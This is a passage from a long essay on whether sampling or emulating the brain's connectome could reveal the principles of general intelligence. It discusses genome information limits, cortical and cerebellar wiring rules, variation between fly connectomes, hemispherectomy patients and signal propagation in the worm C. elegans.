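An emulation project has to produce accurate models of neurons, rules for how synapses change, and working copies of smaller brains. AI developers could use any of these without waiting for the rest. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if researchers learned to run the cortex's small circuits and learning rules efficiently, the result could help AI as a general learning system. Their roadmap also puts a mouse emulation well before a human one. If a mouse emulation could learn, engineers would have a mammal's cortex in software. They could enlarge it or remove parts to see what mattered, which is slow or impossible in a living animal.

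Some people who worry about the risks of AI oppose emulation research because they expect partial results to leak to AI companies first and help them build machines with some of the brain's abilities but none of its values. They would mostly welcome a faithful copy of a decent person, because it would have human values.

A scan won't show everything a model needs, so Jain and Lichtman suggest using AI to estimate the missing values, such as the strengths of synapses, by fitting the model to recorded brain activity. This fitting can make a model work without making it a more accurate copy. A rival team could go further and train a half-finished brain model on useful tasks, whether or not it still resembled a person. If that produced AGI, the team would have used only part of the connectome.

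Byrnes's argument that engineers can replace messy circuits with simple code also suggests that other approaches will reach AGI before emulation does, because an emulation team has to reproduce every quirk that affects the brain's behavior, including those that are hard to scan or simulate.

Defenders of emulation can reply that scientists may map the human brain before they understand it, as they did with the worm. Slicing tissue and tracing fibres require microscopes, software and money, but no theory of intelligence. If Byrnes is right that a map of the cortex would reveal little about its learning algorithm, a human connectome could exist for years before anyone found a principle in it worth using in AI.

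A finished scan could also shorten the last stage. Sandberg and Bostrom consider a case in which fast computers and scanning are ready and only good models of neurons are missing. Once researchers had those models, they might go from emulating the brains of simple animals to emulating human brains quickly enough to surprise the world. A rival trying to use the same discovery to build a different kind of AGI would then have much less time.

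These replies show that the gap could be short, but not that emulation would come first. If the missing piece were the brain's learning rule, for example, AI developers could start testing it in their own systems immediately, while the emulation team would still have to check its copies on mice and larger mammals before trusting a human one. Funding is also a problem. Sandberg and Bostrom expect large companies to want solid demonstrations before investing, but those demonstrations would be partial emulations, which a rival could use. A government might pay for the scan anyway, for medical reasons, but few would spend $100 billion on a map before anyone had shown what to do with it.

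Lichtman's doubt that the brain has simple principles suggests a better defence of emulation. If there are none, partial emulations won't reveal any, and a rival might learn nothing useful until the copy was complete. But a software copy of part of the cortex that learned well would be valuable to a rival even if nobody could explain it. The defence works only if the brain is impossible to summarise and copies of its parts are useless, and there is little evidence for that.

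All of this assumes that AGI will come from brain research. Companies that train AI systems without brain data don't have to wait for a scan or a principle. Even if AI takes the ten years Marblestone estimates to transform the world, it would do so well before most of the predicted dates for a human connectome. Better AI could speed up the mapping, but proofreading a whole human brain without human help would take very capable software, and developers might already have AGI by then. Even an AGI would need time to make the map, because more than a litre of tissue would still have to be cut, stained and photographed.

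## Whether the wiring follows rules that a sample could reveal

A sample of the brain's wiring can reveal its principles only if the important wiring is repetitive. The first clue is the human genome, which is far too small to hold a list of the brain's connections.

### What the genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each one takes 2 bits to record, because there are four possibilities, so the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits. A list of the brain's wiring would have to name the target of every synapse. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(86 × 10⁹) ≈ 36 bits, so a list of 100 trillion synapses would take

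10¹⁴ × 36 = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. In fact, the genome has room to list only about 170 million synapses, slightly more than the human sample H01 contains. Even this is generous, since the genome also has to build the rest of the body.

The roundworm's genome has room to list every connection among the animal's 302 neurons. A table of all possible connections has about 91,000 entries, and *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the genome can hold up to 200 million bits. The fruit fly's genome is too small for such a list. Naming the targets of the 54.5 million synapses in the female fly's map takes about 930 million bits, more than three times the capacity of the fly's genome, which has roughly 140 million base pairs.

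The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can produce a grid of any size. Real rules often work through molecules on cell surfaces, which help a growing axon recognise suitable partners. Chance then decides between equally suitable partners, and experience strengthens some connections and removes others.

*Lost in translation* uses similar arithmetic to argue that much of the brain's functional architecture can't be the same in everyone. That doesn't quite follow, because a short rule can build the same enormous grid in every brain. The arithmetic shows only that any wiring the genome gives everyone must be describable in 6.2 billion bits.

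This supports the ten percent argument's premise that the wiring is repetitive, but it doesn't show that there are only a few rules. At one byte per letter, 6.2 billion bits is enough for the text of about 1,500 long books. That is tiny compared with the brain's wiring, but far too long to call a handful of principles.

### Zador's case for innate wiring

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thinks the rules in the genome explain most of what animals can do. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), he points out that a colt walks within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs like its biological parents. Even a very good learning algorithm couldn't produce these skills in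 the time available.

Zador concludes that evolution did most of the learning and stored the results in the genome as rules for wiring the brain. The genome is too small to specify every detail of that wiring, a limit he calls the "genomic bottleneck". He suspects that this limit helps, because it may have led evolution to favour general rules that work in many situations.

Anthony Zador sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse brain lacks. In the slides for a talk called *Critique of Pure Learning*, he attributes human success mainly to culture, which passes on knowledge without going through the genome. If he is right, a complete map of a mouse brain would contain examples of nearly all the principles an engineer might want.

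Zador also argues that a machine must be built on the brain's design principles to match human abilities. This argument is weaker now than in 2019, when he could say that AI came nowhere near a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Developers have since made great progress in both without copying a brain. The genome arithmetic doesn't depend on this argument.

Zador thinks the cortex starts with innate scaffolding, which conflicts with Steven Byrnes's view that it learns from scratch. One of Zador's examples is that monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer faces the first time they see them. Byrnes could attribute this preference to the brainstem instead.

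### A network grown from a small genome

Shuvaev's team, which included Zador, tested whether a small set of rules could specify a network that works without any training. They used a large artificial network that did a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and a small one that acted as its genome.

Every neuron in the large network had a label made of ones and zeros, which stood for the molecules on a real neuron's surface. The small network took the labels of two neurons and calculated how strongly they should connect. By doing this for every pair, it could fill in all the large network's weights. The researchers trained the two networks in turn:

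1. They trained the large network briefly on its task.
2. They trained the small network to predict the large network's new weights from the labels.
3. They replaced the large network's weights with these predictions and started again.

For the digits, they ran this cycle 500 times, then tested the large network using only the weights that the small one had generated.

| Task | Numbers in the large network | Compression | Accuracy with generated weights | Accuracy after ordinary training |
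|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | About 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. Shuffling the generated weights for the digit task reduced accuracy to that level, so the small network had learned which connections should be strong, not just how strong a typical connection is. The method also worked on the video game *BeamRider*, where performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

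Compression sometimes improved the result. A simulated cheetah trained in the ordinary way often learned to tumble or slide on its back, which earned as much reward as running. With a mild 4.9-fold compression, it ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. But the rules didn't always help with new tasks. Those for recognising digits slightly slowed the network's learning when it had to recognise clothes instead.

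All these compression ratios are far below 600,000. Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the smallest possible genome for a network grows only with the logarithm of its number of neurons, so a larger network could in principle compress much further. However, a network built from the smallest possible genome might not work well. Their training also pushed the large network towards weights that were easy to compress. The experiment therefore shows that some capable networks are compressible, which is all evolution needed, but it doesn't show that all of them are.

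The digit network also shows when a sample would be enough. At 322-fold compression, 1,973 numbers in the small network, together with the neurons' labels, determined nearly all the large network's weights. A random tenth of those weights would provide about 63,600 examples from which to work out the 1,973 numbers. That should be plenty for anyone who also knew the labels and the form of the rule. Shuvaev and colleagues didn't try this, but they trained the small network on only about a sixth of the weights in each cycle.

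### Why a short rule can be hard to find

Someone mapping a brain doesn't initially know the labels or the form of the wiring rule. In a real brain the labels are partly molecular, so a connectome with molecular annotations would provide more of them than an ordinary wiring map.

The form of the rule is a harder problem, because even a simple rule can be hard to infer from a sample of what it produces. A short computer program can print a billion digits of π, but someone who saw only a stretch from the middle would probably think the digits were random. Zador gives an example closer to the brain. Given the rules of Go, "Find the network that plays Go as well as possible" fully specifies a network. Someone who studied a tenth of the finished network's weights would be very unlikely to infer that instruction.

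If the cortex's main rule is of this kind, perhaps something like "learn to predict what comes next", its adult wiring results from the rule and years of experience. A larger sample would then include more of that wiring without making the rule much easier to see. The genome arithmetic shows that a description of the innate wiring exists, but not that anyone can recover it from the wiring alone.

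Comparing individuals would help separate innate wiring from the rest. In 2024, Philipp Schlegel and colleagues compared brain maps from two fruit flies and found that strong connections, those with more than about ten synapses, were usually present in both. Nobody can do this for people yet, because H01, the only human sample of its size, comes from one woman.

### Repetition in the cortex and cerebellum

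Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University, made the best-known case for repetition in the cortex. In the 1950s he lowered electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. Cells directly below one another responded to the same kind of touch on roughly the same patch of skin, but cells a short distance to the side could respond to something else. He inferred that the cortex consists of narrow vertical columns. By 1978 he was arguing that every region of the cortex does basically the same thing and that regions differ because of their inputs and outputs.

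This idea, called cortical uniformity, has some support from anatomy. Zador notes that the visual and auditory areas have quite similar wiring, though each has peculiarities. Experiments with rewired ferrets, whose auditory cortex received signals from the eyes, also fit the idea.

Some local patterns appear in both mice and people. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* analyses recordings from small groups of neurons in slices of cortex. The data include 2,767 synapses from mouse visual cortex and 363 from human cortex. The mouse synapses were found by testing more than 32,000 possible connections. Pairs of neurons that connect in both directions were much more common than they would be if each connection formed independently. *Organizational Principles of the Primate Cerebral Cortex at the Single‐Cell Level* reports that the layers of mouse and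 monkey cortex have similar clusters of neurons, based on 632,144 neurons in the mouse. That study maps where cells are, not how they connect, so it is weaker evidence of a shared circuit.

The cerebellum is far more regular. Its most numerous neurons, the granule cells, each receive signals from about four incoming fibres. A granule cell's axon rises towards the surface and splits into two branches, which run in a straight line through the flat, fan-shaped dendrites of many Purkinje cells. Each Purkinje cell receives signals from more than 100,000 granule cells, and its axon carries the result out of the cerebellar cortex. This arrangement repeats across the whole cerebellum, so a sample of a few cubic millimetres could show the basic circuit of nearly 80% of the brain's neurons.

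Even here, a sample from the wrong species can mislead. The textbook rule is that each adult Purkinje cell also receives exactly one climbing fibre, a powerful input from the brainstem. In 2023 Silas Busch and Christian Hansel reported that in mice about a quarter of the Purkinje cells with several main dendrites receive more than one. Nearly all human Purkinje cells have that shape, so the rule may fail more often in people than in mice.

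### Rules found in the large mouse map

The MICrONS map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex gives the most detailed evidence about wiring rules in a mammal. Researchers had long asked whether inhibitory neurons simply connect to whatever is nearby. Schneider-Mizell, Bodor and colleagues (2024), in *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex*, studied a column of tissue a tenth of a millimetre wide on each side. They made more than 46,000 corrections to the tracing of its 1,352 neurons, then examined the 70,884 synapses that inhibitory neurons in the column made on excitatory ones.

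Most inhibitory neurons concentrated their synapses on a few types of excitatory cell, even when other types were within reach. For example, two excitatory types in layer 2 are intermingled and look similar, but cells of one type received an average of 95 synapses from the column's inhibitory neurons, while cells of the other received only 38. The inhibitory neurons fell into 18 groups according to their targets. Most groups contained more than one kind of inhibitory neuron, such as one that contacts the cell bodies of the target types and another that contacts their outer dendrites.

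The column was also a good sample of its surroundings. Its inhibitory neurons made over four times as many synapses outside it as inside. When the researchers compared how each neuron divided its synapses among excitatory types in the column and in the whole volume, the correlation was 0.90, though they had to predict the types of the cells outside the column. This is encouraging for working from samples, but it compares the same neurons in one piece of one mouse's brain, so it doesn't show that the pattern holds in other regions.

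The same column contained no chandelier cells, although this well-known type of inhibitory neuron appears elsewhere in the volume. It had only eight examples of a newly discovered type that mainly inhibits the inhibitory cells that act on or near the cell body. One type of excitatory cell received highly selective inhibition, but from a single neuron, which isn't enough to establish a rule.

In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) looked for a link between wiring and activity. They traced the axons of 148 neurons and identified 4,811 neurons that received their synapses. Both groups had recorded responses to videos. For comparison, they used neurons whose dendrites came within five micrometres of an axon but didn't form a synapse with it. Connected pairs responded more similarly than these unconnected pairs. This "like-to-like"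 rule held within and between visual areas and across several layers.

Connected neurons that respond more similarly tend to have larger synapses between them, but the tendency is weak. Among 6,608 connected pairs, the correlation between similarity of response and synapse size was 0.032, so similarity accounts for roughly 0.1% of the variation in synapse size. It would be nearly useless for predicting the size of any particular synapse.

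A single sample can also hide a wiring rule. Earlier studies found that neurons in the upper layers of the primary visual cortex tend to connect if they prefer edges at similar angles. Ding and colleagues didn't find a significant effect there, because unconnected neurons preferred similar angles too. They think the piece of cortex they studied happens to have an unusual bias towards certain angles.

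Other studies support parts of this picture. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* also found the like-to-like rule, using different measures of similarity, but its 19 neurons and their 570 targets came from the same mouse. *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome* (Reimann, Egas Santander and colleagues, 2024) and *The synaptic architecture of layer 5 thick tufted excitatory neurons* analysed the same map and also found targeted inhibition. *Functional specificity of recurrent inhibition in visual cortex* (Znamenskiy, Kim and colleagues, 2024) provides more independent evidence, because it measured responses and connections directly in mouse visual cortex without this map. It found that one class of inhibitory cell most strongly inhibits the neighbours that share its visual preferences and excite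 it strongly.

Engineers may learn little new from the like-to-like rule. When Ding and colleagues trained an ordinary artificial network with 1,000 units to classify images, its connections developed the same pattern. Removing those connections hurt its performance more than removing random ones of the same strength. The rule therefore seems useful, but training produced it without anyone copying it from the mouse brain.

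### Where the repetition breaks down

In 2023 Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared gene activity in cells from eight areas of human cortex and found the same 24 broad classes of cell in all of them. But the proportions of the excitatory classes varied a lot between areas, and the primary visual cortex had specialised cells of its own. H01 comes from the temporal lobe, so researchers who generalised from it to the visual cortex would get some details wrong.

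The arrangement of cells also differs between species. In cats and monkeys, visual cells that prefer edges at the same angle sit together in columns. Bopp, da Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Pyramidal Cells Make Specific Connections onto Smooth (GABAergic) Neurons*, note that these columns seem to be completely absent in rodents, where cells with different preferences are mixed almost at random. A map of the mouse brain alone would not reveal that other species have columns. But mice can see without them, which suggests that an engineer could safely leave them out.

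H01 contained features that nobody had expected. Over 96% of connections had just one synapse, but a few axons made as many as 50 on a single cell. Some deep neurons had one large dendrite that pointed in either of two mirror-image directions, and some axons coiled into tangled whorls. Nobody knows what any of this is for, or whether the woman's epilepsy caused some of it. If about a millionth of the brain held several surprises, the rest surely holds more. But most of these oddities occurred repeatedly within one cubic millimetre, so they are common enough to appear in a small sample.

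The greatest variety of cell types is below the cortex. Kimberly Siletti and colleagues (2023) measured gene activity in more than three million cell nuclei from about 100 places in the brains of three donors. They sorted the cells into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, and found especially high diversity among the neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain. This agrees with Chen and Macosko's findings in mice.

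More types could mean many more rules. If every pair of subclusters had its own rule for how often they connect, there would be about 11 million rules (3,313²). The true number is much lower, because some subclusters aren't neurons and most types never come into contact. Even 11 million rules, at 8 bits each, would use less than 2% of the genome's capacity. So although the genome is too small to list the brain's connections, it could easily hold millions of unrelated rules.

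### How much each region would require

The cerebellar cortex is the best case for sampling. A few cubic millimetres of human tissue, taken from several places to check for local differences, should reveal its basic circuit. These samples wouldn't show where in the rest of the brain each part of the cerebellum sends its output.

Local circuits in the cortex should also generalise fairly well if researchers sample every area. A widely used map by Matthew Glasser and colleagues divides each half of the human cortex into 180 areas. One cubic millimetre from each area in one half would total 180 cubic millimetres, about 0.015% of the brain. One sample per area might not be enough, as Ding's missing effect shows, but ten per area would still be only 0.15%.

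Long-range connections in the cortex require a different approach because no route between areas is a copy of another. With 180 areas in one half of the brain, there are 180 × 179 = 32,220 possible one-way routes between them. Researchers would have to cover the whole cortex, but they could follow a sample of the axons on each route without tracing every synapse.

Other parts fall in between. In the hippocampus, which is important for memory, *Connectomic reconstruction from hippocampal CA3 reveals spatially graded mossy fiber inputs* shows that some inhibitory neurons connect selectively to one subtype of excitatory cell, much as they do in the visual cortex. However, only a sample from the hippocampus could show which cells are involved. In the striatum, *A Multimodal Atlas Reveals the Anatomical Distribution of Medium Spiny Neuron Subtypes* shows that in five macaques the mix of cell types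 changes from one part to another, so one small block would probably miss some types.

Researchers would need a nearly complete map of the hypothalamus and brainstem, because many of their circuits seem to do one particular job. They would also need to map these structures in more than one person, because each brain has only one or two copies of a circuit, too few to tell its general design from the quirks of an individual.

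## Whether general intelligence depends on one particular wiring

Nearly everyone has general intelligence, but no two brains are wired identically, because learning changes synapses and people learn different languages, faces and skills. General intelligence therefore can't depend on one exact set of connections. It could still depend on features that all human brains share, and it is much harder to say how much of the wiring those features include.

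### How much wiring differs between individuals

Nobody has compared two human brains synapse by synapse, so the best measurements of how wiring varies between individuals come from fruit flies. Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, compared the FlyWire map with the hemibrain, an earlier map of about half of another female fly's brain. They sorted the neurons into types, then checked whether two types that connect in one brain also connect in the other.

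Only 53% of the connections in the hemibrain also appeared in FlyWire. Even the two halves of the FlyWire brain shared only about 60% of their connections. Most of the mismatches were weak connections. A hemibrain connection with a single synapse had a 42% chance of appearing in a given half of the FlyWire brain, while one with more than ten synapses appeared over 90% of the time. These strong connections make up only 16% of the total but contain about 79% of the synapses.

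The strength of the shared connections varied too. Those with 30 synapses in the hemibrain had an average of 29 in FlyWire, but a quarter of them had fewer than 13, and one in twenty had only one or two. Mapping errors explain some of this. Schlegel's team simulated such errors and found that about 65% of the variation in strength between the two halves of the FlyWire brain fell within the range those errors would produce.

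The FlyWire fly also had nearly twice as many of one type of Kenyon cell, a neuron that flies use to remember smells. Each cell received about 5.8 kinds of smell signal on average, compared with 8.8 in the other fly. According to the team's model, a brain with more of these cells can tell smells apart best if each cell receives fewer kinds of signal. The two flies therefore seem to do the same job with different wiring, though this conclusion comes from a model and not from the flies' behaviour.

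Human brains probably vary more than fly brains do. Most of the fly cell types that the team matched have one neuron in each half of the brain, so researchers can find the same cell in different flies. Nobody expects to do that for most of the human cortex. Schlegel and colleagues say it is less clear how much vertebrate brains vary, but that researchers generally expect structures below the cortex to vary less than the cortex does. This would fit Steven Byrnes's view that the genome specifies much of the wiring in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

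### People with large parts of the brain missing

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, an operation called a hemispherectomy. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues studied six adults aged 20 to 31 who had lost a hemisphere in childhood (*Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults with a Single Cerebral Hemisphere*, 2019).

| Hemisphere removed | Age at surgery | Verbal comprehension | Perceptual organisation |
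|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 months | 91 | 72 |
| Right | 4 years | 109 | 95 |
| Left | 6 years | 101 | 95 |
| Right | 7 years | 105 | 74 |
| Left | 8 years | 109 | 89 |
| Right | 11 years | 118 | 86 |

The average person scores 100 on both tests, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The six patients averaged 105.5 for verbal comprehension. Both patients who had lost the left hemisphere, which handles most language in most people, scored above 100. The six patients averaged about 85 for perceptual organisation, which includes solving visual puzzles.

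The researchers also scanned the patients' brains at rest. In healthy people, certain groups of brain regions, called networks, become more and less active together. The patients had the usual networks in their remaining hemisphere, and regions within each network were about as closely linked as in healthy people. But activity in different networks was unusually closely linked. By this measure, four of the six patients were above the 95th percentile of a comparison group of 1,482 people.

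The researchers chose patients who were doing well, so these six people don't show what usually happens after the operation. When Moosa and colleagues followed up 115 children in 2013, most could walk and had adequate speech, but fewer than half could read well. Even patients with good outcomes usually have weakness on one side of the body and can't see half of their visual field. In Caltech's *Patients missing one brain hemisphere show surprisingly intact neural connections*, Kliemann acknowledges these challenges but is still amazed by what the patients can do.

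A child's brain is also better at reorganising itself than an adult's, though an adult's can sometimes adapt too. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a middle-aged man who lost the use of one hemisphere after a massive stroke. Six years later they considered him high-functioning, and his brain networks were more closely linked than normal, like those of Kliemann's patients. But he is only one person, and he had already spent decades learning with both hemispheres.

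Other people are born without a cerebellum, which normally holds about 80% of the brain's neurons. In 2015 Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman in China who had none. She did not walk until she was seven, and her speech was hard to understand until she was six, but as an adult she had only mild to moderate problems with movement.

*Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polymicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* describes a case that turned out worse, following a girl with almost no cerebellum from age five to fifteen. At first she had mild intellectual impairment, poor coordination, and difficulties with language, memory and planning. Her verbal memory had declined by eleven, and her everyday skills and mental health were much worse by fifteen. Parts of her cortex were also malformed, and she had rare variants of a gene linked to psychiatric problems, so the missing cerebellum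 may not have caused all of her difficulties.

Losing the cerebellum removes 80% of the brain's neurons but probably a much smaller share of its synapses, because most of the missing cells are granule cells, which have very few inputs each.

Some people are born without the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of axons that joins the two hemispheres. Guadarrama-Ortiz, Choreño-Parra and de la Rosa-Arredondo (2020), in *Isolated agenesis of the corpus callosum and normal general intelligence development*, report that some of these people have severe intellectual disability, while others develop normal intelligence. Even people who seem unaffected can have subtle difficulties that appear as they get older and face harder mental tasks.

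These conditions are rare, so it is hard to predict how the next patient will do, but one intelligent adult who lacks a part of the brain is enough to show that general intelligence is possible without it. By that standard, general intelligence doesn't require both hemispheres or a corpus callosum. The evidence about the cerebellum is weaker, because the surviving patients have more varied problems and few have had detailed intelligence tests.

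### Ferrets that see with the auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur and colleagues at MIT rewired the brains of newborn ferrets. They damaged the structures that normally receive signals from the eyes and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, which relays them to the auditory cortex. Axons from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, so the auditory cortex received visual signals.

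In the grown ferrets, many cells in the auditory cortex responded to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. Cells that preferred similar angles formed clusters, although the arrangement was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex.

In 2000 von Melchner, Pallas and Sur showed that the ferrets could use these signals. They had rewired only one side of each ferret's brain, and they trained the animals to respond one way to light and another way to sound. When they then showed a light where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets gave the response for light, not the one for sound. The ferrets saw less detail through the rewired side than through a normal visual pathway.

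The auditory cortex can therefore support vision without the exact wiring of a visual cortex. But it has the same layers and many of the same cell types as the visual cortex, so it isn't an arbitrary network, and the result fits cortical uniformity. The surgeons operated on newborns, so this is another case of early plasticity. The experiments tested the animals' vision rather than their intelligence.

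### Intelligence and the organisation of the whole brain

Some neuroscientists think intelligence depends on how the whole brain is organised, which might seem a reason to map all of it. In *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome*, Wilcox, Hemmatian and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on MRI scans of 831 healthy young adults and checked their results on another 145 adults.

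Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean something narrower than the ability AI developers hope to build. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers summarise this tendency in a single score, called *g*. The study examined why some people have a higher *g* than others, but not why people can reason at all.

The team combined two kinds of scan, one that traces large bundles of axons and one that records activity at rest. Petrova (2026), in *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence*, explains that the resulting model estimated how much information each connection could carry. The researchers then used these estimates to predict each person's *g*. The results supported four predictions:

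- Connections across many networks help to predict *g*. Models of the whole brain were more accurate than models of any single network.
- Weak connections between distant regions are important. They may be easier to adjust than strong ones when a person faces a new problem.
- People with higher scores have more "modal control", meaning that some of their brain regions are better placed to push the brain into states of activity that are hard to reach.
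- Their brains are also more "small-world". In a small-world network, neighbouring regions are tightly connected, but a signal can still reach a distant region in a few steps.

*General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, a much larger study of nearly 39,000 people, gives a better estimate of how strongly brain connections are related to *g*. The strongest associations were around 0.3, where 1 would usually mean a perfect match. An association of 0.3 accounts for roughly 9% of the differences between people (0.3 squared is 0.09). A model that combines many connections might do better. Still, 0.3 is about as strong as the well-known link between *g* and brain size, and knowing that people with bigger brains score slightly higher on tests isn't enough to design a mind.

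Researchers also disagree about which features matter. *Decoding the human brain during intelligence testing* found significant links to intelligence in just four regions, two at the front of the brain and two further back. In those regions, links to a wider variety of networks went with higher intelligence, which supports the idea that connections between distant regions are important. *Structural and dynamic functional controllability* concludes that different measures of control overlap too much for researchers to tie them to separate kinds of intelligence, which is a problem for the result about modal control.

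Even a perfect prediction of *g* from MRI wouldn't show which synapses matter, because the scans are too coarse to resolve them. Two people with identical scans could have very different wiring.

Comparing people also reveals only the features that vary. Everyone in the study had a beating heart, so having one couldn't predict anyone's score, even though nobody could have taken the tests without it. Similarly, a circuit that every healthy person has could be essential to reasoning and still show no correlation with *g*. The correlations don't establish causation either. Petrova points out that years of intellectual work might change a person's brain connections, rather than the connections making the person good at that work.

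In an article from the University of Notre Dame, Barbey says that many AI systems still struggle to apply what they know in new situations. The article suggests that general intelligence in machines may require more than adding or enlarging specialised abilities. But if what machines lack is the brain's large-scale organisation, engineers may not need a synapse-level map to copy it.

Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz published a simple recipe for a small-world network in 1998. Suppose 1,000 points form a ring, and each connects to its ten nearest neighbours. Getting from one point to another takes an average of about

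1,000 / (2 × 10) = 50 steps.

Replacing 1% of the connections, 50 out of 5,000, with connections to random points cuts the average by more than three-quarters, while neighbouring points stay almost as tightly connected as before. Each run of this procedure produces different wiring, but nearly all the results are small-world networks. Most of them are useless for thinking, so being small-world can't be what makes a brain intelligent, and whatever else the brain needs isn't visible at this scale.

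### How much brain a mind needs and how much people have to map

How much brain a person needs to be intelligent is a different question from how much of a brain researchers need to map to learn how it works, so the hemispherectomy patients don't show that half a connectome would be enough for AGI. Similarly, a plane with two engines can fly on one. An engineer could learn how the engines work by taking one of them apart, but would still have to study the wings to learn how the plane flies.

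How much of the brain a person needs does matter to someone who wants to copy a brain without understanding it. A team could scan one of Kliemann's patients, who have only one hemisphere, and an accurate emulation of that brain would be generally intelligent. So even this approach doesn't require the full connectome of a typical human brain.

The patients lost one whole hemisphere but kept the other intact, which is very different from losing half of all their connections at random. A team copying only one hemisphere would still need nearly all of its wiring, so this would reduce the work by less than it sounds. Scanning one hemisphere of a healthy person might also not work, because the patients' brains had years to adapt.

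Robin Hanson guesses that for many jobs, it might be possible to delete 50% to 90% of a brain emulation before its performance suffered too much. He suggests that the brain may be a large collection of mental tools, with many more than any one task requires. Evolution could have kept the extra tools because they made it easier to find useful new combinations. If so, someone could train an emulation for a particular job and then delete the parts that the job doesn't use. Hanson has no measurements to support his estimate, and nobody has a human emulation to test it on.

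The top of Hanson's range would leave a tenth of the brain, but this doesn't support the claim that ten percent of the connectome would be enough for AGI. As with the pruned fly simulations, someone would have to start with the whole brain to learn which tenth to keep, and a different job might need a different tenth.

Learning the brain's design could require less than one hemisphere, because the two hemispheres are similar enough that either can take over much of the other's work. It could also require parts of several people's brains. Researchers had identified 5,235 types of neuron in the hemibrain based on their shapes. Schlegel and colleagues couldn't reliably find about a third of these types in FlyWire, and concluded that most of the missing ones probably weren't consistent from one fly to another. They recommend comparing at least three hemispheres before defining a new type. A team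 with a complete map of one human brain would face the same problem, and might learn more about the design from matching samples of several brains.

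## Whether the wiring shows what a circuit computes

Even with a list of the neurons and connections in the right parts of the brain, from as many people as they need, researchers would still have to work out what each circuit does with its signals. Anyone trying to learn design principles from a sample of the wiring, or from a few chosen regions, assumes they can do this. Someone copying a whole brain can skip this step, but only if a model built from the map behaves like the original.

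### A complete map of a worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* should be the easiest test, since it has only 302 neurons and its wiring was mapped forty years ago. In the 2010s, as Schons recounts, the OpenWorm project combined the wiring with models of ion channels and the worm's body. BAAIWorm, a newer model from China, added feedback between the simulated worm's movements and its surroundings. Neither behaves enough like a real worm to count as an emulation. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, from September 2026, still describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

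Missing data about the cells is one reason it is hard to tell from the wiring what a circuit computes. Most modellers give every neuron in the worm the same properties, although the real neurons behave in many different ways. *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models with generalization capability for non-spiking neurons* explains that nobody has measured the properties of most of these neurons.

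In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how signals travel between the worm's neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds, they stimulated one neuron with a laser for a fraction of a second and recorded the others with a microscope. Using 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

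In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. The second neuron was more likely to respond if the two were directly connected, as expected from the map. But in a large share of the directly connected pairs, it consistently failed to respond.

A signal can also travel between two neurons through others, so looking only at direct connections doesn't fully test the wiring map. The team therefore built a simulation from the worm's wiring, estimated from gene activity which connections were excitatory and which inhibitory, and stimulated the simulated neurons in the same way. Real pairs tended to respond more strongly where the simulation predicted a large response. Across all pairs, though, the predictions had an R² below zero, which means they were less accurate than guessing the average response every time. When the researchers adjusted the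 strengths and signs (excitatory or inhibitory) of the existing connections to fit the measurements as closely as possible, the match improved but was still poor.

Some signals were evidently travelling outside the wiring. To test whether neuropeptides carried them, Randi's team repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms whose neurons can't release neuropeptides properly. Fewer pairs of neurons responded in the mutants, and the responses matched the wiring somewhat better. The researchers also identified 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides, some in less than a second.

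The experiment has limits. The worms couldn't move during the recordings, and the added genes made them sluggish even when they could move. The simulation's assumptions about how fast neurons react may also be wrong. Neuropeptides might matter less for fast signals in a human brain, because they have much further to drift.

A later study from the same laboratory gives the worm's wiring map more support. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* describes how Matthew Creamer and colleagues trained a model on some of the recordings and tested whether it could predict the rest. They allowed signals to travel only along connections in the map. The model captured responses even between neurons with no direct connection, through indirect routes. It did badly when the team scrambled the map or removed the restriction. Andrew Leifer, who runs the laboratory, concludes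 that most signalling follows the wiring.

These results are compatible because researchers can't predict the worm's activity well from its wiring when they have to guess everything else, but can when they also have recordings to train a suitable model on. However, the explanation is only in the trained model, and Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved in the work, points out that people still can't see where in the model the predictions come from.

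### Many settings for the same circuit

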